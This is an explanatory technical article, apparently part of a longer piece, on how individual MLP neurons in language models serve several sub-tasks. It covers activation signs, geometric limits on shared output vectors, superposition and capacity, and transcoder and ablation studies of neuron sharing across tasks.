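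### Neuron 9005 in Gemma-2-2B

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it activates positively and negatively on recognizably different kinds of text. Avrahamy and colleagues used ROTATE to split its gate, up and output vectors into channels, then compared the channels with the texts that produced its most positive and most negative activations.

| | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
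| Example texts | C code full of comparison and minus signs; a formal sentence about subtraction | "it wasn't until 1817"; "for many years" |
| Activation on the first example | +2.76 | −4.53 |
| Matching gate channel | "negative", "Negative" | "until", "Until" |
| Matching up channel | "negative", "positive" (reading +1.76) | "until", "Until" (reading −2.25) |
| Tokens promoted | "negative" and "positive"; closing brackets in code; dashes and minus signs | "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't"; "until" and its Spanish and French equivalents; "wait", "waiting" and "waited" |

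The gate vector responds to both kinds of text, but the up vector points towards words for polarity and away from "until", so the product of the two readings is positive for text about polarity and negative for phrases about time. These readings explain the sign of the activation better than its size. For the code example, the listed gate value of 2.16 times the up value of 1.76 is 3.8, but the activation is 2.76. For the example with "until", the product is −9.9, but the activation is −4.53. Avrahamy and colleagues use the readings only to predict the sign.

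They conclude that the neuron performs two distinct functions, depending on the sign of its activation. This describes the inputs fairly, but the outputs are not independent. The same output vector pushes "until" up in the sentence about 1817 and down in the C code, and does the reverse for closing brackets. This probably does little harm, because closing brackets are unlikely in a sentence about the history of a city and "until" is unlikely in a C expression. Tokens promoted by the same sign can also conflict. After "it wasn't", the word "until" is a sensible continuation and "waited" is not, but a negative activation promotes both.

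One hand-picked neuron doesn't show how common this pattern is. In addition, the list of promoted tokens comes from the output channels rather than the neuron's full vocabulary projection, and the channels can partly cancel one another.

A comparison of descriptions for 20 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives somewhat broader evidence for treating positive and negative activations separately. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model judge which of two descriptions better explained an activation. For positive activations, descriptions that used only the up channels for that sign won 78% of their comparisons, while descriptions that pooled all the up channels won 35%. For negative activations, the figures were 58% and 38%.

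### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they read

For some neurons, the two opposite outputs make up a single function. Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by comparing the direction of the output vector with the directions of the gate and up vectors. Suppose a neuron's up and output vectors both represent the word "review", and its gate vector represents "the next word should be a verb". When a verb is expected, the neuron strengthens whatever the residual stream already contains along the "review" direction. If the stream contains "review", the neuron adds more of it. If the stream contains the opposite of "review", the up reading is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector and makes "review" even less likely.

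They call this conditional enrichment. If the output vector points the opposite way from the up vector, the neuron weakens whatever it reads, which they call conditional depletion. Their full scheme has six classes:

| Class | Output vector compared with the up vector | Output vector compared with the gate vector |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | along the same line |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | unrelated |
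| Depletion | opposite | along the same line |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated |
| Proportional change | unrelated | along the same line |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated |

A proportional-change neuron might have "review" as its gate and output direction and "a verb is expected" as its up direction. When "review" is present, the neuron promotes "review" if a verb is expected and suppresses it otherwise. An orthogonal-output neuron writes a direction that neither of its input vectors reads. In the conditional classes, a slightly negative gate value reverses the effect, so a conditional enrichment neuron then acts as a depletion neuron.

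Across 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, the median cosine similarity between a neuron's up and output vectors was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Enrichment neurons dominated in the early to middle layers, while later layers tended more towards depletion. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add detail to the representation of a concept, as a first step in recalling facts about it. They think the later ones sharpen the prediction by removing what is no longer needed.

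The trend appears in every model tested, but the explanation is a hypothesis, because the classification uses only the weights and doesn't show how often each neuron fires. The classification also counts a cosine similarity of 0.5 as similar, even though only a quarter of the output vector's squared length then lies along the input direction. A neuron at that threshold strengthens the direction it reads but writes mostly in other directions.

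Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose gate and up vectors are nearly orthogonal but seem to represent the same concept. They call this "double checking". Neuron 9005 looks like an example, since "until" and "negative" appear among the channels of both its gate vector and its up vector.

### What transcoders reveal about the two signs

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. It usually has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a small number, often a few dozen, are active on any token. Each unit, called a feature, has its own input direction and output direction. Researchers developed transcoders because they considered individual neurons too polysemantic to be useful and hoped each feature would stand for a single concept.

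Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of these features are near-copies of neurons. They count a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. For this comparison, they treat each neuron as two units, one that adds the output vector and one that subtracts it. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median matched neuron had two neuron features, typically one for each sign.

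A transcoder would need at least two features to copy a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative, because a feature's activation is normally zero or positive. The transcoder copied the neuron's own directions even though nothing in its training refers to individual neurons, which is more informative than its use of two features.

In some neurons, positive and negative activations serve related purposes. A model has to track how many characters the current line contains to break lines of a fixed width at the right place. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons in Gemma 3 4B that fire most strongly at a particular position in the line. Neuron 4858 in layer 20 has one matching feature for its positive activations and another for its negative ones, and each feature follows the neuron's activations of that sign across the line.

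The share of a transcoder's feature activations that come from neuron features depends on the model and on how one measures it. With a threshold of 0.6, the share two thirds of the way through the network ranges from 38% in Llama 3.2 1B to 83% in Gemma 3 27B. With a threshold of 0.7, the average share over the second half of each network ranges from 14% to 59%, and it exceeds half in 7 of 13 transcoders. Neuron features are clearly common in late layers, but the claim that they make up over half of activations there doesn't hold for every transcoder.

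Neuron features also capture most of what the transcoder gets right about the layer's local behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how small changes to the input affect the output of the real layer and of the transcoder. The similarity between the two was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached the same similarity, while all the other features together reached about 0.05.

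Other results are less favourable to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular word pairs, such as "social security". The example that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right pair in 76% of cases, compared with 0% for the best neuron. The figures for two other transcoders, for Qwen 3 4B, were only 22% and 3%, so the result depends heavily on the training method.

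The paper's claim that only neuron features correspond to something stable in the MLP is also too strong. One type of transcoder had only about 13,000 neuron features, but about 67,000 of its features reappeared after retraining from a different random start.

In an experiment on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the sign of a write reduced accuracy much more than removing the write. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 63 transcoder features that closely matched the output directions of these neurons. Subtracting these features' contribution from the layer's output reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Subtracting it twice, which reverses its sign, reduced accuracy to 43.7%.

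Another 24 features matched the neurons less well and had no noticeable effect when removed on their own, so the paper treats them as artifacts of training. But removing all 87 features reduced accuracy to 30.6%, compared with 75.2% when only the other 63 were removed, so the weaker features may act as a partial backup.

### Whether size can separate sub-tasks

The size of the activation can't change the ratio between the amounts a neuron adds to different logits, but it can change which token has the highest logit. Suppose the rest of the model puts "coffee" ahead of "tea" by 2 logits. The toy neuron adds 3 to "tea" and 2 to "coffee" for each unit of activation, so "coffee" still leads at an activation of 1, but "tea" leads at an activation of 4. If the neuron's activation is 1 in one sub-task and 4 in another, it changes the top token only in the second.

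Strong and weak activations seem to occur in different kinds of text. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, the model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, it did noticeably worse with neurons than with features. A neuron's strongest activations are therefore fairly consistent in meaning, while its weaker ones are more mixed.

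The weaker activations also have some structure. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's activations form several coherent clusters when grouped by which other neurons fire at the same time. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 instead of one neuron dedicated to "red". The transcoder has features for "red" that combine two to four neurons. A neuron's activations that coincide with such a feature form their own cluster, separate from the neuron's unrelated uses. The evidence is preliminary, and the clusters did not correspond to transcoder features in general.

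A later neuron with a threshold could respond to strong writes and ignore weak ones. Transcoder features show that such a cut-off can work. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features fire about a third as often as the neurons they match, on a subset of the same contexts. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether a matching feature fires, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 238 features whose output direction closely matched the neuron's, the median was 0.977, but 29% scored below 0.7. The low scores were concentrated among features whose input direction matched the neuron's poorly.

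A threshold can separate two sub-tasks only if the neuron's activation differs in size between them. If it doesn't, a later component would also have to read what other neurons or attention heads have written, such as the output of neurons that fire in only one of the sub-tasks.

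## How many sub-tasks one output vector can serve

One output vector can serve any number of sub-tasks if they all need the same direction added to the residual stream. If they need different directions, the number depends on how similar those directions are and how much harm the unwanted part of each write does.

### Four cases

| What the sub-tasks need | Example | What limits sharing |
|---|---|---|
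| The same push | " an" before "apple", "hour" and many other words | Only the input side: the neuron has to fire in all these contexts and in few others |
| Different tokens, each implausible in the other's contexts | "button" after "able to press", "conference" after "post-match press" | How much probability the unwanted tokens already have |
| Different tokens, all plausible in the same contexts | " though" and " however" | The neuron raises all of them, so other components have to choose |
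| Opposite pushes | "tea" over "coffee" in one context, "coffee" over "tea" in another | Activations of one sign can serve only one of the two |

When several sub-tasks need the same change to the residual stream, one output vector can serve them all without compromise. Recognising their contexts is harder, because a neuron computes only one or two dot products with its input. Earlier layers have to represent a shared feature, such as "the next word starts with a vowel sound", along a direction to which the neuron responds. Contexts with little else in common then produce the same activation.

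The "press" neuron is an example of the case where each token is implausible in the other's contexts, at least if the neuron's function is to predict the next word. With the invented scores from the first section, an activation of 3 multiplies the odds of "button" over "conference" by 20. But if the rest of the model puts the odds at 10,000 to 1 for "conference" after "post-match press", the neuron only reduces them to 500 to 1.

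For " though" and " however", the rest of the model has no such overwhelming preference, and the neuron can't supply one. A ReLU neuron can't push in opposite directions, but a gated neuron can, by changing the sign of its activation.

Many pairs of sub-tasks will fall in between. For example, two contexts may both need a noun, but not the same one. How well one vector can serve both depends on the angle between the two pushes they need.

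### The geometric limit

Suppose each of *K* sub-tasks requires a push along its own unit vector *uᵢ*, such as the direction that raises the logit of "tea" most efficiently. If the output vector *w* also has length 1, its dot product with *uᵢ* is the cosine of the angle between them, which measures how much of the write goes along *uᵢ*.

If the wanted directions are all orthogonal, they can serve as the axes of a coordinate system, and the cosines are the coordinates of *w* along these axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of all the coordinates of *w* add up to 1. Therefore

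*(w · u₁)² + (w · u₂)² + … ≤ 1*, where the sum runs over all *K* directions.

If the vector serves all *K* directions equally, its cosine with each is at most 1/√*K*. Whenever the neuron fires for one sub-task, it pushes just as hard along the directions for the others. With ten sub-tasks, each wanted push comes with nine unwanted ones, which add up to a vector √9 = 3 times as long as the wanted push.

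A longer output vector or a larger activation strengthens the wanted push and the interference in the same proportion. Aligning the vector more closely with one sub-task's direction reduces the relative interference in that sub-task but increases it in the other. For example, if the output vector has cosines of 0.9 and 0.44 with two orthogonal directions, the unwanted push is about half as strong as the wanted one in the first sub-task and about twice as strong in the second. These two ratios always multiply to 1, so the interference can't be weaker than the wanted push in both sub-tasks.

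Related directions are easier to serve together. Suppose that every pair of wanted directions has the same cosine similarity *c*. The best compromise then points along their sum. The sum has a dot product of 1 + (*K* − 1)*c* with each direction, and its squared length is *K* times that number. Dividing the dot product by the length gives the cosine with each direction:

*√((1 + (K − 1)c) / K)*

| Number of directions *K* | Cosine with each, *c* = 0 | Unwanted part relative to wanted part, *c* = 0 | Cosine with each, *c* = 0.5 | Unwanted part relative to wanted part, *c* = 0.5 |
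|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 0.74 | 0.9 |

(The unwanted part here is everything in the write that is orthogonal to the direction the current sub-task needs.)

For orthogonal directions, the cosine keeps falling towards zero as *K* grows. For directions with a similarity of 0.5, it never falls below √0.5, or about 0.71, because the output vector can point along what they have in common. But a vector that points along the common part of "tea", "coffee" and "soda" promotes drinks in general and doesn't help the model choose between them. When *K* is 2 and *c* is −1, the cosine is zero, because the two directions are opposite and a vector that serves both equally can't push along either.

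The bound applies to a single neuron and treats all interference as equally harmful. In practice the limit is looser, because other neurons can cancel part of an unwanted write and some unwanted writes do no damage.

### When sharing pays

Training will make a neuron serve several purposes only if this reduces the model's prediction errors. The clearest analysis of this trade-off comes from Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They define the capacity of a feature, meaning some property of the input, as the fraction of a dimension that the model devotes to it. If *Wᵢ* is the list of weights with which feature *i* feeds into a layer's neurons, its capacity is

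*Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / [(Wᵢ · W₁)² + (Wᵢ · W₂)² + …]*, where the sum runs over all features, including *i*.

A feature's capacity is a fraction whose numerator grows with the strength of the feature's own weights and whose denominator grows with their overlap with the weights of other features. Capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of neurons.

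With one neuron, each *Wᵢ* is a single number, and the formula reduces to the square of that number divided by the sum of all the squares. This matches the expression for the squared cosine in the geometric limit, with input weights in place of the coordinates of an output vector. If *K* features share one neuron equally, each has a capacity of 1/*K*.

Scherlis and colleagues then ask how training should divide up the capacity. Their toy model has to compute a weighted sum of squares, *v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …*, with fewer neurons than there are features. The weight *vᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*, and each neuron squares its reading. A neuron that serves two equally important features computes

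*(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂*

The last term is an error, but it is zero whenever either feature is absent. If both features are rare, they hardly ever occur together, so the neuron's output is nearly always correct.

In the best solution, the model adds capacity to each feature until a little more would reduce the loss by the same amount for all the features that share. This common value acts as a price, and a number *λ* represents it in the solution. With *k* for the kurtosis of the features, the result when *k* is above 3 is:

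- Features with an importance above *λ* get a full dimension to themselves.
- Features with an importance below 2*λ*/(*k* − 1) get nothing.
- Features in between share dimensions, and the more important ones get more capacity.

Rare features have high kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability *p* and its values when present are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis *k* is 1.8/*p*. A feature present 10% of the time has a kurtosis of 18, which puts the lower limit for sharing at about 0.12*λ*. At 1%, the limit drops to about 0.01*λ*. When the kurtosis is 3 or less, which here means the feature is present at least 60% of the time, sharing never beats all-or-nothing, so the model gives each of the most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest.

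Experiments with six features and three neurons matched this pattern, including when ReLU or GELU replaced squaring. The exact boundaries apply only to the toy model, which also assumes that features occur independently. A more general principle is that features share only when extra capacity is equally valuable to each of them.

These results concern a neuron's inputs more than its output vector. The toy model's output is a single number, so every feature needs the same change to the output, and errors arise only when two features occur together. A neuron whose sub-tasks need different changes makes an unwanted change every time it fires, even if only one of the sub-tasks is present. Rarity alone is therefore not enough for sub-tasks to share an output vector with little error, because the unwanted change must also be harmless in the contexts where it occurs.

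Scherlis and colleagues also tested an earlier toy model from Anthropic, in which each feature has its own output. The pattern was broadly the same: common features were represented fully or not at all, and rare ones shared dimensions. But over a wide range of settings, features had a capacity close to one half, which they attribute to pairs of features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A gated neuron could hold such a pair by using one sign of its activation for each feature.

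### How softmax limits the damage

For a neuron's direct effect on the logits, harm depends on probability. Suppose the rest of the model gives token *t* a probability of *pₜ*, and the neuron adds *sₜ* to its logit. This multiplies the token's term in the softmax by exp(*sₜ*), so its new probability is:

*new pₜ = pₜ exp(sₜ) / [p₁ exp(s₁) + p₂ exp(s₂) + …]*

Geva and colleagues use the same factor in their 2022 paper to explain how a single neuron's write changes the output distribution. (They leave out the final normalisation, as does the arithmetic here.)

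Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the logits of two tokens with prior probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001, and leaves all other logits unchanged. Multiplying the two priors by exp(3), about 20.1, gives 0.402 and 0.002, while the other tokens still contribute 0.98. Dividing by the total of 1.384 gives new probabilities of 0.29 and 0.0015. The same logit increase raises the first probability by 27 percentage points and the second by about 0.14, and the odds between the two tokens stay at 200 to 1.

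If the first token is the correct one, also raising the second adds almost nothing to the loss. The loss is the usual training objective, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability. Raising unwanted tokens adds more to it when they were already plausible or when there are many of them. In the table below, the wanted token always starts at a probability of 0.02 and would reach 0.291 if the neuron raised it alone.

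| Unwanted tokens that also get +3 | Wanted token afterwards | Unwanted tokens afterwards, in total | Increase in loss due to interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.0001 | 0.290 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| One token at 0.02 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.0001 each | 0.122 | 0.610 | 0.87 |

The unwanted push in the second row does more than 170 times as much damage as the identical push in the first. In the last row, each unwanted token is as unlikely as the one in the first row, but their combined starting probability is five times that of the wanted token.

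The tokens' starting probabilities roughly determine how many sub-tasks can share a vector through their direct effects. If the wanted tokens start with a total probability of *P* and the unwanted ones with *Q*, and the vector raises all their logits equally, the wanted tokens can never exceed a total probability of *P*/(*P* + *Q*), however large the activation. Suppose a neuron serves 21 sub-tasks with separate groups of tokens. If *P* is 0.02 and the other 20 groups have a probability of only 0.0001 each in the current context, the wanted group can still reach 91%. The interference is small if other components have already made the wrong tokens unlikely. The geometric limit alone would suggest that the vector can't serve 21 orthogonal directions, because its cosine with each would be only 0.22.

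Those components can write to the residual stream before or after the neuron, because contributions to the logits add up in any order. But this protects only against the neuron's direct effect on the logits. A later neuron or attention head that reads one of the unwanted directions may respond to it, even if the corresponding tokens have almost no chance of appearing next.

### The neuron favours a group and other components choose the member

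Even when several of the tokens a neuron promotes are plausible, the neuron can still help by narrowing the choice. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies four models released between 2021 and 2024, mainly Llama3-8B, which has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, for example, fires on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it promotes the right answer, 158, along with about thirty wrong ones.

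Other neurons promote other groups of numbers that include 158. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for 140 to 165, and a third for numbers that end in 8. Only 158 belongs to all three groups, so its logit rises by 6, and no other number's rises by more than 4. Its odds against the numbers that gain 4 rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, although none of the three neurons promotes 158 alone.

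Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They used activation patching to find the important neurons. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule such as "the answer is in a certain range", though a match required only that about 60% of the problems that activated a neuron most also fit the rule. Some neurons responded to just one of the two numbers in the problem, and their output vectors often encoded information for later layers rather than possible answers.

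For each of the four operations, about 45% of the important neurons were important for that operation only. The rest also mattered for at least one other operation, which may not require a second kind of effect on the output. A neuron that promotes the numbers 150 to 180 is useful for any sum, difference, product or quotient in that range, as long as its input weights make it activate for all of them.

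### How much do tasks share neurons?

Most measurements of neuron sharing compare whole tasks, such as addition and answering science questions. They show how often unrelated tasks depend on the same neurons, but not how many sub-tasks each output vector serves, because each task contains many sub-tasks.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the parts being compared. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested six tasks on five models with up to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much every part of the model contributed to the model's answer and kept the top 10% of parts. They defined a task's "circuit" as the parts that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this separately for attention heads and whole MLP blocks (all the neurons in one layer), and for individual neurons.

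The test of how specific a circuit is sets the circuit's activations to zero and compares the drop in accuracy on its own task with the average drop when the other tasks' circuits are removed instead. The two figures in each cell come from different methods of estimating contributions.

| Parts | Share of a typical example's parts that the task circuit covers | Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
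|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, removing the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks about as much as it damaged that one. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each of these blocks contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using different neurons in it. The circuits made up of individual neurons hardly overlapped, except between the easy and difficult versions of one set of science questions.

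The tasks probably share more neurons than the lack of overlap between their circuits suggests. Three of the six tasks were multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. A neuron that promotes "B" would be useful in all three, but mainly on examples where "B" is a likely answer. It could easily appear in fewer than half of the examples, the minimum for inclusion, and so be left out of every circuit. The low coverage figures, around 4%, are consistent with many neurons being useful on only some of a task's examples.

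Removing one task's neurons also harmed other tasks more than their shared neurons would explain. In Gemma-2-2B, removing another task's neuron circuit reduced accuracy on four of the tasks by an average of 26% to 31%. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced it by 55% to 72% on the other three. Some of the wider damage may come from switching off about 2,000 neurons at once. It is also uncertain which neurons are important, because the circuits that the two estimation methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

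In larger models, related tasks share more neurons than unrelated ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) selected the 0.1% most important neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They grouped the tasks into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. The selected neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same group and 3.0% for two tasks in different groups. Two random sets of this size would overlap by 0.1% or less.

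They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values from a slightly altered problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average for other tasks in the same group and by 2.5% for tasks in different groups. Language neurons were the most specific: replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on non-language tasks.

However, Han and colleagues score importance in a way that misses some shared neurons. They compare pairs of problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and multiply the change in a neuron's activation by its estimated effect on the answer. A neuron that promotes every number from 100 to 120 may fire equally strongly for both problems, since the answers are 101 and 102. Its score is then zero, even if the model can't produce a number in the right range without it. The method finds neurons that promote a specific number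 within the range, but tends to miss those that promote the whole range. Li and Subramani's scores also depend on differences between paired problems, so they have the same limitation to some extent.

A comparison with zero activation doesn't have this blind spot, and it turns up much more sharing in some models. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, multiplied each unit's activation by its estimated effect on the probability of the right answer. They selected the top 0.5% of units for each of seven tasks: three legal tests, mathematics, medicine, common-sense reasoning and translation. (Their units include some in the attention layers.)

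| Model | Units selected per task | Units selected for all seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,570 | 2,055 (37%) |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 (20%) |
| Gemma-3-12b-it | 9,338 | 1,310 (14%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 (6%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 |

Onami and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models and found that switching off the units for any one task reduced accuracy to nearly zero on almost all the others. After they took out the units common to all seven tasks, switching off the remaining units for a task mainly damaged performance on that task.

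The accuracy figures from this experiment are noisy, and they seem to depend partly on how the model formats its answers. Switching off random units raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on a Chinese legal test from 25% to 46%. Switching off the selected units lowered its score on the common-sense test from 83% to 0%. Guessing would score 50% on that test, which offers two answers, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers altogether.

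Models that process images as well as text seem to have mostly task-specific neurons too. In two such models, *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) found that most neurons critical for at least one of four tasks, including captioning and reading text in images, were critical for only one.

Studies that look only at activations report even more overlap. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2 neurons with the highest peak activations for each of two classes of film reviews, and found that over 60% of the selected neurons were the same for both. Random selections of that size would overlap by 30%, and a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the result, so the figure is weak evidence of how many different uses an output vector has.

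An older study across languages shows how misleading the word "shared" can be. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same input in ten languages and called a neuron "all-shared" if its activation was positive in all ten. Switching off these neurons, about 10% of the total, reduced accuracy on a German reasoning test from 41.8% to 3.5%, while switching off a random 15% had no effect. The test has three possible answers, so 3.5% is again far below chance.

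"All-shared" means shared between translations of one input, not between tasks. Almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all of a task's examples, so the study doesn't identify a permanent set of universal neurons. It does show that, at least in that model, the neurons active in every translation matter far out of proportion to their number.

### A shared neuron may have only one job

A neuron that matters for two tasks may make the same contribution to both. For example, a neuron that promotes answer letters would be important for multiple-choice tests of both law and medicine, but its output vector would have only one use. Similarly, a neuron that helps the model recognise the end of a question could support every task that involves questions.

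Li and Subramani make this objection to earlier research on larger parts of models. One study found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads, and took this as a sign that the model solved both in a similar way. But parts can also overlap because every task needs them. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six of Li and Subramani's tasks shared three attention heads, and one of these attended mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, which isn't a method for solving any particular problem. They did not analyse what the 14 shared MLP blocks do.

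It is just as easy to undercount a neuron's sub-tasks. A neuron that matters only for addition counts as task-specific, but it may promote one set of numbers that is useful for some addition problems and another set that is useful for others. By the definition used here, it serves two sub-tasks, although comparing addition with other tasks would not reveal this.

Showing that a neuron has two jobs would require testing parts of its output vector separately. Suppose the vector is the sum of a part that promotes numbers and a part that promotes legal terms. Removing the first part should then harm performance on arithmetic but not on legal questions, and removing the second should do the reverse. If removing the same part harms performance on both tasks, the neuron is making one contribution that both tasks use.

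## How groups of neurons correct for each other's fixed outputs

A neuron can't remove the unwanted part of its own output, but another neuron can cancel it. Suppose three ReLU neurons have the output vectors A + B, A − B and B − A, where A and B are orthogonal and have length 1. One sub-task needs an output along A, and the other needs an output along B. If the first and second neurons both fire at an activation of 1, their outputs add up to 2A. If the first and third do, the sum is 2B. The first neuron therefore serves both sub-tasks without interference, although its output vector has a cosine of only 0.71 with each direction, the most that a single vector can have with both.

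This takes three neurons for two sub-tasks, one more than if one neuron wrote A and another wrote B. Gated neurons need only two, because a negative activation turns A − B into B − A. Fewer than two is impossible, because the combined output of *n* neurons is a combination of *n* fixed vectors, and such combinations span at most *n* independent directions.

Within that limit, every neuron can serve every sub-task. Here are four gated neurons that share four orthogonal directions:

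| Output vector | Activation to write A | To write B | To write C | To write D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C + D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A + B − C − D | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A − B + C − D | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A − B − C + D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of the four writes | 4A | 4B | 4C | 4D |

With exact correction, one output vector can serve many sub-tasks, but the layer still can't write more independent directions than it has neurons. It can handle more sub-tasks than it has neurons only if its outputs contain some error.

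The correcting neuron also has to recognise the sub-task. In the three-neuron case, the neuron with output vector A − B must fire when the sub-task requires A and stay inactive when it requires B. A neuron that can distinguish these cases could have had A as its output vector instead, so the arrangement makes most sense when the correcting neuron also has other uses.

### When the partner fires weakly

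If the first neuron fires at 1 and its partner at *s*, the sum is (1 + *s*)A + (1 − *s*)B.

| Partner's activation *s* | Sum | Leftover B relative to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A + B | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5A + 0.5B | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.8A + 0.2B | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2A | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5A − 0.5B | −0.2 |

A later neuron that reads B will pick up whatever part of B the partner doesn't cancel. For the direct effect on the logits, an incomplete correction may be enough. Suppose A raises only the logit of "tea" and B only that of "coffee", each by one point per unit, and the two neurons have activations of 4 and 2. The first neuron adds 4 to both logits, which raises both words relative to the rest of the vocabulary. The partner creates the whole difference between them by adding 2 to "tea" and subtracting 2 from "coffee". "Tea" therefore gains 6 and "coffee" gains 2, so the odds of "tea" over "coffee" rise by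 a factor of about 55, even though "coffee" still receives a quarter of the total increase.

### Asymmetric superposition

A trained network can find a form of correction that uses fewer neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes it in small models that receive a list of numbers, most of them zero, and must output the absolute value of each. One ReLU neuron can handle an input's positive values and another its negative values, so 40 neurons can compute the function exactly for 20 inputs. When non-zero inputs were rare enough, models with 40 neurons and 100 inputs handled more than 40 of them, with some interference.

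Suppose one neuron is responsible for positive values of *x₁* and negative values of *x₂*. It could weight the two equally, or it could respond strongly to *x₁* and weakly to *x₂* and make up for this with its output weights. In both versions, the right input always adds the correct value of 1 to its own output:

| Version | Input | Activation | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
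| Equal: ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), output weights 1 and 1 | *x₁* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (unwanted) |
| | *x₂* = −1 | 1 | 1 (unwanted) | 1 |
| Asymmetric: ReLU(2*x₁* − ½*x₂*), output weights ½ and 2 | *x₁* = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (unwanted) |
| | *x₂* = −1 | ½ | ¼ (unwanted) | 1 |

The two unwanted amounts multiply to 1 in both versions, the same trade-off as for an output vector that leans towards one of two orthogonal directions. The asymmetric version puts nearly all the interference in one place, where a second neuron can correct for it.

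That second neuron fires when *x₁* is positive and lowers output 2. With an invented weight of −5, output 2 receives 4 − 5 = −1, which a ReLU at the end of the toy model turns into the correct value of zero. The subtraction doesn't have to be exact, because the final ReLU removes any overshoot. But the correction can cause an error when both inputs are present. If *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = −1, the first neuron's activation is 2.5, so output 2 receives 5 − 5 = 0 when it should be 1. This error matters little as long as the two inputs rarely occur together.

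The pair still uses two neurons for two jobs, so it saves no neurons unless the inhibiting neuron also does something else. A transformer's logits have no ReLU after them either, but softmax has a similar effect because once a token's logit is very low, lowering it further hardly changes any probability. A suppression neuron in a late layer could therefore lower a token's logit by more than another neuron wrongly raised it, with little effect on the probabilities from the excess.

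Many neurons in these toy models had one main input with a large weight and several minor ones with small weights. The main input caused nearly all of their strongest activations, while the weaker ones had mixed causes. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found a similar pattern in Gemma 3.

One neuron subtracting from another's output is no proof that it is cleaning up interference. As *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) points out, some functions need negative weights even when there is no compression at all. The standard example is "exactly one of two features is present":

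ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) − 2 · ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂* − 1)

With one feature present, this gives 1, and with both it gives 2 − 2 = 0. Here the subtraction is the computation itself. The paper suggests that one way to tell the cases apart is to check whether several features are affected at once, as they should be with interference from superposition.

### Arithmetic: wrong answers that don't add up

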